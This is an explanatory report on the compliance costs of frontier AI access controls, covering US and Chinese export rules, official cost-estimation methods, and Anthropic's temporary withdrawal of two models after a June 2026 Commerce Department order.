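# Compliance costs of frontier AI model access controls

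## What is an access control on a frontier model, and what does a developer do to comply?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. An access control is a rule or measure that limits who may use such a model or which of its capabilities they may use. Governments impose some by law, mostly for national security. Companies adopt others voluntarily, to prevent misuse or to protect their business.

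The compliance cost of a rule is what a party spends or loses to comply, beyond what it would have spent or lost anyway. That includes staff time, software, late launches, lost customers and a less useful product. The subject drew wide attention in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models and the company withdrew both models from all customers. What a developer must do to comply depends a lot on how people reach the model and which fact about them determines whether they may use it.

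### Routes to a model

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the trained numbers a computer uses to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, so developers of closed models keep them on servers they own or rent and let people send requests.

In a chat app, each person has an account with the developer, who can read the traffic, slow it down or close the account. Businesses more often use the API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that the developer hosts. The developer knows which customer holds the API key, but usually not which employee typed the question. If the customer sells a product built on the API, the developer does not know who that product's users are. Cloud companies also resell models on their own platforms, and the reseller then holds the contract and the billing details.

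These chains can be long. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note about the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a sales platform, a code-management tool or an autonomous agent might run on a restricted model. Some integrations adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could be using a restricted one without anyone having chosen it. The firm told clients to check model aliases and fallback settings, and whether an outside provider was still routing traffic to the suspended models.

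*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after releasing a model: monitor usage, limit its rate, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these controls over any copy of the weights that somebody downloads. The person holding the copy can also remove its safety training, as earlier researchers did to a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that frontier weights should stay off public sites, though they grant that open weights allow private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. A developer that has published its weights cannot obey a later order to exclude anyone from them.

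A developer that hosts a model can reliably cut off access to it, but hosting does not identify who is using the model. Most of the difficulty in complying with access rules comes from identifying users.

### What a control can turn on

Location is the easiest fact to observe because each request arrives from a network address, though users can disguise theirs. Nationality is harder to observe, since a French engineer working in California is still a foreign national, but nothing in her requests to a model shows that.

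Ownership rules require checking the user's employer and its parent companies, not only the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule of this kind, in force since November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule covers computing power, not models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

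A developer can also admit people by profession or purpose, such as security researchers who want to find software flaws before attackers do. Releasing a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users is usually called trusted access. For example, Anthropic made Fable 5 available to general users and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available to a more limited group, according to Greenberg Traurig. Toh and Jain propose making such vetting standard for the most capable systems, with public bodies rather than developers setting the tiers.

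Finally, a government can make the decision itself, by approving releases in advance or by approving the list of customers. The United States already has a looser arrangement, in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that no published standard connects the center's findings to any restriction, so a developer cannot predict which test results would make it lose part of its market.

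Some of these controls are legal duties and others are company policy, though they can look identical from outside. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to companies more than half owned by entities in China or another unsupported country, although no statute required it to. A company can soften its own policy, phase it in, or tolerate some mistakes, but it can't do the same with an export rule, and the Commerce Department can fine it even for an unintentional violation. The distinction also affects cost estimates, because checks that a developer would have run anyway are not a cost of the law.

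### How US export law reaches a model

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Act puts "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military or similar uses, under the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. A core part of these regulations is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number.

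A company that wants to export an item first checks whether it is on the list. The item's entry and destination determine whether the company needs a licence, which is the Bureau's permission for a particular export, often with conditions. Standing exceptions remove the need for a licence in some transactions. Cremean notes that an item not on the list may still need a licence, because separate controls on particular users and uses apply to anything of US origin.

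US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents and refugees. It covers technology and source code, so its classic case is an engineer who reads controlled designs at work, and it was not written for someone who types a question into a hosted program. The Bureau advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is a service and falls outside the regulations. Hoefer asks whether the export, when a model answers a prompt, is the weights, the act of computing the answer, or the capability itself. The regulations define what is exported when someone sends a file, but he writes that they fit "awkwardly" when applied to a service that anyone can call at any hour.

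The Bureau can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that a named item now needs an export licence because it might otherwise reach a dangerous use or user. The duty begins when the company receives the letter, which the Bureau need not publish. Nvidia received such a letter about two of its AI chips in August 2022, and the public learned of it from the company's securities filing. The June 2026 order also came as a letter. It was still unpublished when Hoefer wrote three days later, so other companies had to guess its scope from second-hand accounts.

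The Act lets the Bureau issue even general rules without prior notice or public comment. It did so in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which concerns a rule extending restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. The Bureau published that ownership rule in September 2025, suspended it in November for a year, and has now extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Compliance departments have to decide whether to build screening for a rule that may not return.

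### The 2025 rule on model weights

Until 2025 the United States mostly controlled AI hardware, and Cremean describes its few controls on AI software as narrow. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers for chip exports and added category 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The category covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with an exception for companies from the United States and a group of close allies.

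Ordinary chat and API service would have continued as before, because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. The compliance work would have fallen on the few people who decide where a developer stores its weights and who may copy them.

Developers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal took much longer. Gayed (2026) reported it only on December 2, 2026, in an investment newsletter piece titled *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

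### China's draft controls

China has proposed controls with a similar scope. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. As PBS News reported in *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft could also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed.

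A developer's workload depends on which ways of serving foreigners count as an export. According to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but serving it to foreigners through an API, a website, an app or subscription software does not, and neither does providing a light version that runs on the user's own device. A developer can get an automatic licence to deploy the model on its own cloud abroad, which the ministry considers less risky, or to release it as open source. Technology already in the public domain falls outside the controls.

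So the draft is lenient towards both hosted access, where the developer keeps most control, and open weights, where it keeps none. Commercial interest is one likely reason. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains oversight of sensitive transfers. According to the same report, Chinese authorities had discussed in July limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. Such a rule might have given Chinese developers a screening problem much like Anthropic's.

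The four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | A foreign national using either of two models | The nationality of each user, including its own staff and its customers' staff |
| US category 4E091, January 2025 (never enforced) | Sending closed weights abroad | How much computing went into training; who receives the weights, and where |
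| US rule on remote computing, November 2026 | Significant computing power for certain foreign-owned companies | Each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Moving restricted technology out of China | Whether the model meets the technical criteria; who will run the copy abroad |

Under the June order, the number of checks rises with the number of people using the models, which can be millions for a popular product. Under China's draft or 4E091, it rises with the number of transfers, of which a developer may make only a few a year. Early experience in China fits this. Developers there must already register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the catalogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays a claim that both companies completed registration within a week.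 The claim comes from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, and neither company had confirmed it, so it is weak evidence of how a smaller developer would fare.

### The tasks of compliance

Compliance involves six tasks, roughly in this sequence, though a developer under an urgent order may have to start blocking access before it has finished reading the order.

1. Interpret the rule. Lawyers and engineers settle which models, versions and routes it covers, whom it excludes, and from what date. China's draft leaves the exporter to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and counts transfers already under way. With an unpublished letter, the only authority on a doubtful point may be the official who sent it.

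2. Identify users. The developer compares the fact the rule turns on with what it already knows. A billing address may be enough for a rule about location. For nationality it needs a document from each person, and for ownership a company register, sometimes in several countries. Where a reseller or business customer stands in between, the developer has to obtain the information from them or rely on their word.

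3. Block the excluded users, and only them. Engineers have to close each route separately, including the automated ones, and restrict the developer's own employees where the rule applies to them. If they cannot separate the two groups, the choice is between breaking the rule and cutting off people it permits.

4. Keep records. US export regulations generally require five years of them. Greenberg Traurig advised even Anthropic's customers to preserve evidence of when they suspended access and which model they used instead.

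5. Handle appeals. Any check produces false positives, legitimate users or requests that it wrongly blocks, and somebody has to hear their complaints, look at further documents and restore access. The developer may have an appeal of its own to pursue, against a refused licence or a broad reading of the rule.

6. Report to the authorities. The November 2026 computing rule, for example, also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, among them Singapore and Brazil. It spares shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters, but the exporter must report them. In China the equivalent is an entry in the commerce ministry's online system before the transfer takes place.

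## How are compliance costs measured, and what figures have governments produced?

Governments measure compliance costs mostly in staff hours, because the time a task takes is fairly easy to estimate and the hourly cost of labor is known. This method leaves out losses such as a delayed launch or a departing customer, which can cost a developer much more. Official figures are much smaller than the ones companies quote, partly because they cover fewer kinds of cost.

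### Kinds of cost

Companies incur one-off costs when a rule is introduced, as lawyers read it, engineers build a new check into the sign-up process, and managers write a procedure and train people to follow it. Recurring costs last as long as the rule does and cover checking new customers, rechecking existing ones and hearing appeals. To combine the two, analysts spread the one-off cost over several years, with interest, and add it to the yearly costs. Both include paperwork, meaning the forms, reports, certificates and records that a company prepares for the authorities. Agencies often publish a figure for paperwork alone, which is easy to mistake for the cost of the whole rule.

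Delay costs money even when nobody is working on compliance. If a developer waits three months for approval to sell a model, it earns nothing from the model in that time, and a competitor may release a better one first.

A developer can lose sales to customers the rule excludes, legitimate customers who fail or refuse a check, and those who switch to a supplier with fewer restrictions. The cost to the developer is the lost profit on those sales, not the lost revenue, because it no longer has to supply the computing. If it is short of computing capacity, it may be able to sell the freed capacity to other customers. A company can therefore truthfully report that a rule put $100 million of revenue at risk and still lose much less than that.

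A restriction can also make the product worse for customers who keep access, for example when a filter refuses harmless requests or an extra login step breaks an automated process. The harm shows up in the accounts late and indirectly, through cancellations or lower use.

Developers can pass compliance costs on to customers by raising prices or by requiring customers to screen their own staff. A price rise only transfers a cost, so adding it to the developer's spending counts the same money twice. The customers' screening work is a separate cost, which an estimate based only on the developer's budget omits.

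### The baseline

A rule's compliance cost should include only the costs that the rule adds. If a developer already spends $2 million a year on checking customers, and a new law requires checks that cost $2.5 million a year, the law costs it $500,000 a year. Analysts call the existing $2 million the baseline, or business as usual. Once the law is in force, nobody can observe what the developer would have spent without it, so the baseline is always partly an assumption.

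The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, led to a public dispute about compliance costs. The draft required providers of "high-risk" AI systems to run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. The think tank CEPS had studied the costs for the Commission with two consultancies. It estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up such a system and another €71,400 a year to maintain it, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021).

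Commission staff left the cost of quality management out of their assessment. They said most companies that make AI systems already had it, and that counting it would be "misleading". Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, did count it, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Each approach fits some companies, since a maker of medical devices has had such procedures for years, while a new company with five employees probably has none.

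For frontier developers the baseline is even less certain, because their voluntary checks are recent and they may have adopted some of them in anticipation of regulation. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began refusing to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies. If a law now required the same refusal, an analyst who took the company's policy as given would put the added cost near zero, while one who believed Anthropic adopted the policy because it expected such a law would count nearly all of the cost. Estimates also depend on the order in which rules arrive. Once a developer has built an identity check for one rule, a second rule that needs the same check appears to add almost no cost, and repealing only one of the two saves almost nothing.

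### The Standard Cost Model

The usual tool for pricing paperwork is the Standard Cost Model, which Dutch officials developed and other European governments took up in the 2000s. Northern Ireland's manual, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Measuring Administrative Costs* (2014), draws on an international version. The formula multiplies four numbers:

cost per year = hours per response × hourly wage × number of respondents × responses per year

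The hours are those of a normally efficient company, and the wage includes overheads. US agencies use the same arithmetic, often without the name.

A proposal by the US Commerce Department, printed in the Federal Register (2024) in January of that year, provides an example. It would have made US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. One of the duties was to process reports from foreign resellers, and reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. In the department's high scenario this takes an operations manager 40 hours a year, at $118 an hour, in each of 1,378 companies:

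40 hours × $118 × 1,378 companies × 1 time a year = about $6.5 million

Lawyers' time adds another 40 hours per company at $157 an hour, or about $8.7 million across all companies, which brings the cost of this one duty to $15.2 million a year. In the low scenario, about 6 companies each need 8 hours of a manager's time and 20 hours of a lawyer's, for a total of $25,525.

The high figure is almost 600 times the low one, mainly because the department was very unsure how many companies would have to do the work. It was fairly sure what the work involved, and its estimate of the cost per company rises less than threefold, from $4,084 to $11,000, while the number of companies rises 220-fold.

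The assumed wage can also change the result a good deal. The Commerce Department doubled mean US wages for managers and lawyers to cover benefits and overheads. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), California's economists used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for a privacy rule, which came to $6,768 per business for 120 hours of work. Rinehart recalculated it at $148 an hour, a crowdsourced rate for cybersecurity consultants, and got $17,760. Frontier developers pay engineers and export lawyers well above the national mean, so official wages probably understate the cost of their time.

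The formula leaves out delay, lost sales and worse products. It can therefore give a good estimate of the cost of filling in a form, but it misses almost all of the cost of a rule that closes a market.

### Burden hours

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a US agency generally cannot collect information from the public without approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. To get approval, the agency estimates the burden hours, the staff time needed to complete its paperwork. The Standard Cost Model also multiplies these hours by a wage, but many agencies do not. Rinehart reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates in 2018 and found that 76 did not convert the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies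 often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely checked the estimate once the collection was under way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that a standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes, an export filing takes 3 minutes, and recordkeeping takes less than a minute. The same notice allows 15 hours for a company's request to be removed from a restricted list, so BIS does allow more time when it expects a company to argue its case.

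The law counts the time needed to read the instructions and search for the information as burden hours. The 29.7-minute figure is also an average over applications for every kind of controlled item. Half an hour may be about right for an existing customer's repeat order of a machine part, but an application for a frontier model, or for the chips that run one, would involve much more work.

Some of the extra work is paperwork that BIS counts elsewhere. An exporter of technology may have to attach a letter of explanation that describes the technology and includes the recipient's certification that it will not release the data to nationals of certain countries. According to PRIA's *Commerce Bureau Reviews Export Tech Explanation Form* (2026), which summarises a March notice, the Commerce Department expects each letter to take between 30 minutes and 2 hours. It expects 5,002 respondents and 8,945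 hours of work a year, and puts the cost to the public at $0. That figure excludes staff time, which US agencies report in hours, and covers only outlays such as equipment or outside services.

Other compliance work does not appear on a form. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The Federal Register text requires the applicant to show that the sales will not take foundry capacity away from US customers, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers. The recipient must also screen its own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. A company can type these assurances in half an hour, but it needs production forecasts, sales records and a working screening system to support them.

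The half-hour estimate also excludes the time spent deciding whether a licence is needed, the wait for a decision, and the sales lost if the licence is refused. For a frontier developer with a few large transactions, these costs could easily exceed the cost of filling in the form.

### US estimates from 2024 to 2026

Four US rules and proposals come closest to an access control on frontier models. Two of them concern computing power and would affect a model developer mainly through the data centres it rents or runs.

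| Rule or proposal | What it concerns | Official estimate | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification by cloud companies, January 2024 | Computing power | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year | Not final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind it |
| Reporting on frontier models, September 2024 | Models and large computing clusters | 5,000 hours a year, all companies together | Not final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind it |
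| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Model weights and chips | 800 more submissions | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote access to advanced chips, November 2026 | Computing power | About half an hour per licence application, BIS's standing figure | In force since November 19, 2026 |

#### Customer identification by cloud companies

The January 2024 proposal is no longer current, but it still contains the most detailed official estimate of what a customer-identification duty might cost a technology company. It would have required providers of rented computing infrastructure and their resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep the records for two years, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and certify each year that their identification programmes were up to date. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large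 AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. A company could have applied for an exemption from the identification programme if it found that less burdensome.

The department estimated the cost of seven activities. In the high scenario, running the identification programmes costs $71.5 million a year and updating them costs $72.8 million, together 84% of the total. The annual certificates and the reports to the government account for about 13%. The department therefore expected most of the expense to come from identifying customers rather than from filing, which is what burden-hour estimates usually measure.

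The totals average roughly $11,000 per company in the low scenario and $93,000 in the high one. Either amount would be small for a large cloud provider. The high total probably overstates the cost to the industry as a whole, because it is based on 1,837 companies. According to the Federal Register text, four large providers dominate the market. The text also mentions roughly 1,800 US telecommunications resellers, nearly all with fewer than 500 employees, but the department had no data on how many of them sell cloud computing.

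The estimate does not apply well to a popular AI product. The department assumed that an employee would need an average of 20 minutes to identify one customer and record the result. At the department's assumed wage of $118 an hour, each check would cost about $39, and checking a million customers would cost about $39 million. No developer would check that many people by hand. The seven activities in the estimate also exclude the business lost when customers leave because of the checks. The department could not put a value on the rule's benefits, so it could not show whether the rule was worth its cost.

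#### Reporting on frontier models

In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies with AI models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds report to it every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal would not have restricted who could use a model. BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying, and it expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. With 15 companies, that is roughly 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time.

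BIS did not convert the 5,000 hours into dollars. At the wages in the cloud proposal, those hours would cost the industry about $590,000 to $785,000 a year, or $39,000 to $52,000 per company. Three trade groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told BIS that its estimate of the hours was significantly too low.

According to Rinehart, Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, gave a trade publication a much larger estimate, saying the rule could cost companies between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Those sums equal 5,000 hours at $114 and about $163 an hour. Wan may have counted the whole industry's hours for each company, which would make the estimate about fifteen times too high. If so, the estimate does not support the trade groups' complaint, though the complaint could still be correct for other reasons.

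Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work, producing estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company. He calls all such estimates "heroic". Neither BIS nor the chatbots had records of the work to draw on, because nobody had yet done it.

#### Model weights

Of the four, only the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send a model anywhere. In the published rule, BIS expected 800 more submissions and said they would fit within the burden totals already approved. It estimated that each licence application would take 29.6 minutes. If all 800 were licence applications, they would take about 395 hours a year, or roughly $47,000 at the cloud proposal's wage for a manager. That is very little for a worldwide licensing system that covered advanced chips as well as model weights, because burden hours capture only a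 small part of the work.

The weights control alone required judgements that would have taken far longer than half an hour. It exempted closed models that had taken less computing than would be needed to match the best model with published weights on widely used benchmarks. A developer relying on this exemption had to classify its own model using official guidance, or ask BIS to do it. It also had to count the computing used in later training as well as in the original run. Anyone who fine-tuned a published model remained exempt up to a limit. If the US subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured countries trained a covered model on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company was to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the weights.

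The rule also avoided a large compliance cost by not requiring a licence for releases to foreign employees within a company headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country. A US developer could therefore have let its French or Indian engineers keep working with the weights without checking anyone's nationality.

The dollar figure is missing for a legal reason. BIS can issue export rules without first inviting public comment, so the law requiring an analysis of effects on small businesses did not apply, and BIS prepared none. The cloud proposal went through public comment and included detailed cost tables. Export rules can skip both public comment and cost analysis, which is one reason there is so little official cost data on the kind of rule most likely to restrict access to a model.

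#### Remote access to advanced chips

The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries is the only one of the four in force. It applies to centres that supply "significant" computing power, which according to Morrison Foerster means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Facilities that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among them.

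The estimate for completing the application form is again half an hour, and most of the work is again outside the form. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the restricted countries indirectly own or control them. The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre starts serving a restricted company above the limit years after the chips arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, which would be an engineering project.

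A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may face future export restrictions. BIS will review applications case by case, so the operator cannot know in advance whether it will keep those customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, which probably lets operators keep some of their largest Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the details.

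The costs fall first on data-centre operators and chip sellers, and the rule does not require a model developer to identify the people who use its chat app. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule materially narrows BIS's lenient position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

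### The claim that the EU AI Act adds 17%

The best-known number in debates about the cost of AI regulation is 17%. It comes from a study that CEPS, ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission, which published it on April 21, 2021, with its proposal for the AI Act. DataGuidance's *EU* (2021), a news item about the study, soon presented the number in its headline as 17% of total AI investment costs, without the conditions attached to it.

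The Center for Data Innovation then brought the 17% figure to a much wider audience. According to Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the Act would also cost a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system up to €400,000. The paper attributed the 17% to the Commission's own impact assessment, though the figure came from the outside study.

CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to systems that were high-risk under the Act, and only if the company met none of the requirements already. A company that already tests its systems for accuracy, for example, would pay less, because accuracy is one of the requirements. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, while the Commission expected 5% to 15%.

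If a tenth of AI investment goes to high-risk systems, the first condition alone cuts the total from €31 billion to about €3 billion over five years, because an extra 17% on that tenth is 1.7% of all AI investment. The second condition lowers the total further, by an amount that depends on the baseline. CEPS believes Mueller arrived at €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to one year's maintenance. That would be a fair estimate of the first-year cost for a company that has no such system and faces the highest set-up cost, but it is too high for a typical company.

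CEPS was defending its own work, but it is the best authority on what its number meant. It also conceded that other researchers could reasonably dispute the 10% assumption. Mueller had a point when he told a reporter that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. In his own paper, he put 35% of the economy by value in high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the draft covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, for instance, it covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

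The trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. This later estimate is higher than the corrected figure, but the two are hard to compare because the 2021 study estimated costs for a draft that changed considerably before it became law.

Neither number is much help in estimating the cost of an access control. The 17% figure covers the work of making a high-risk system accurate, documented and well managed, and a provider could do all of that without refusing any customers.

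## What happened when Anthropic was ordered to exclude foreign nationals?

The main cost of the June 2026 order was the loss of service, which burden hours don't measure. Fable 5, the only one of the two restricted models on general sale, was unavailable to Americans as well as foreigners for almost three weeks, then returned without a nationality check. The episode is therefore good evidence of what an immediate deadline can cost, but much weaker evidence of the cost of sorting users by nationality, because Anthropic never did this.

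### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

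The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It followed a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, says the letter required an "individually-validated license" "until further notice". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models that evening, and Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 the next morning.

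Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that some customers' automated work froze mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff spent much of the following two weeks in daily talks with officials, a compliance cost that nobody has quantified.

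On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

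The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own apps and API on July 1, and said it would restore the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it could. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had restored it to a set of US organisations, but after the controls ended it was still consulting the government about its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

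### Why everyone lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic said it withdrew the models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Neither problem alone would have forced a full withdrawal, because a developer with every user's nationality on file could have obeyed the order the same evening, and one without those records could have started collecting them if given time.

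Applying for licences would not have solved the problem quickly. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At the Bureau of Industry and Security's standing estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, individual applications for just one million foreign users would take about 495,000 hours. The department could have accepted a single application for a large group. Its June 26 list did something similar, but took two weeks to negotiate.

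Anthropic could still have been fined if it had blocked only the users who appeared to be foreign. A billing address in Ohio does not show that a customer is American, and even an honest mistake can bring a fine. Because the letter included a threat of penalties, a cautious lawyer would probably have recommended the full shutdown.

Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. Cutting off every American customer put far more pressure on the government than cutting off only foreigners would have. But Anthropic was preparing to go public and had good reason to keep its best product on the market, so its legal explanation is believable without a political motive.

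### Could Anthropic have kept some customers online?

The most obvious alternative was to keep serving vetted US organisations, but the June 12 wording also barred their foreign employees. A US bank, for example, could not have let a French engineer on its security team use Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen its Mythos 5 partners and knew who they were, but it would have had to rely on each partner to identify its foreign employees and keep them out.

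The June 26 letter removed that problem by exempting the listed organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to check whether an organisation was on the list, instead of checking each person's nationality. The partial return therefore does not show that Anthropic could have obeyed the original order for these customers.

A few customers might have managed to comply with the stricter version. Defence contractors often track which employees are foreign nationals because other export rules require it. But Kahn reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, which barred contractors from using its models in government contracts. Some of the customers best prepared for a nationality rule therefore had less reason to use the models.

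A notice period would have helped more. With 30 days' notice, for example, Anthropic could have blocked accounts with foreign addresses immediately, asked business customers to certify their staff, and begun checking individual subscribers. Customers could have moved their automated work to another model before it stopped. But Anthropic could not set the deadline itself, and the government could argue that a notice period would let a foreign intelligence service keep using the model until the deadline.

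The strength of that argument depends on what such a user could do in a month. Anthropic hosts the models, so a delay would not have let anyone copy the weights, but it would have allowed more searches for software flaws. Blocking users by location in the meantime would have stopped ordinary foreign customers but probably few spies. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, so a Chinese intelligence officer using Fable 5 would most likely have been using a false location or someone else's account.

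### The rule and its deadline

The shutdown supports the claim that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals within a few hours. It is often cited as proof that nationality rules are unworkable for AI models, but it does not establish that. More time would have made the order easier to follow for some groups of users but hardly any easier for others.

| Who uses the model | What Anthropic could do on June 12 | What several months' notice would change |
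|---|---|---|
| Its own employees | Probably identify and block foreign staff from personnel records | Little; it would still lose their work on the models |
| Staff of Mythos 5 partners | Identify the organisation, but not each person's nationality | Partners could certify their staff |
| Individual Fable 5 subscribers | See payment details and location, but not nationality | It could ask for documents, and would lose some users |
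| Staff of business customers | Identify the customer, but often not the person | Customers could screen staff, if they agreed to |
| Users of products built on Fable 5 | See only the company that sells the product | That company would have to check its own users or drop the model |

These judgements are based on how people reach a hosted model, since Anthropic has not published its own breakdown. Even a perfect method of establishing nationality would leave a large cost, because the developer would still lose its foreign customers. The rule itself causes that loss, so extending the deadline would not prevent it.

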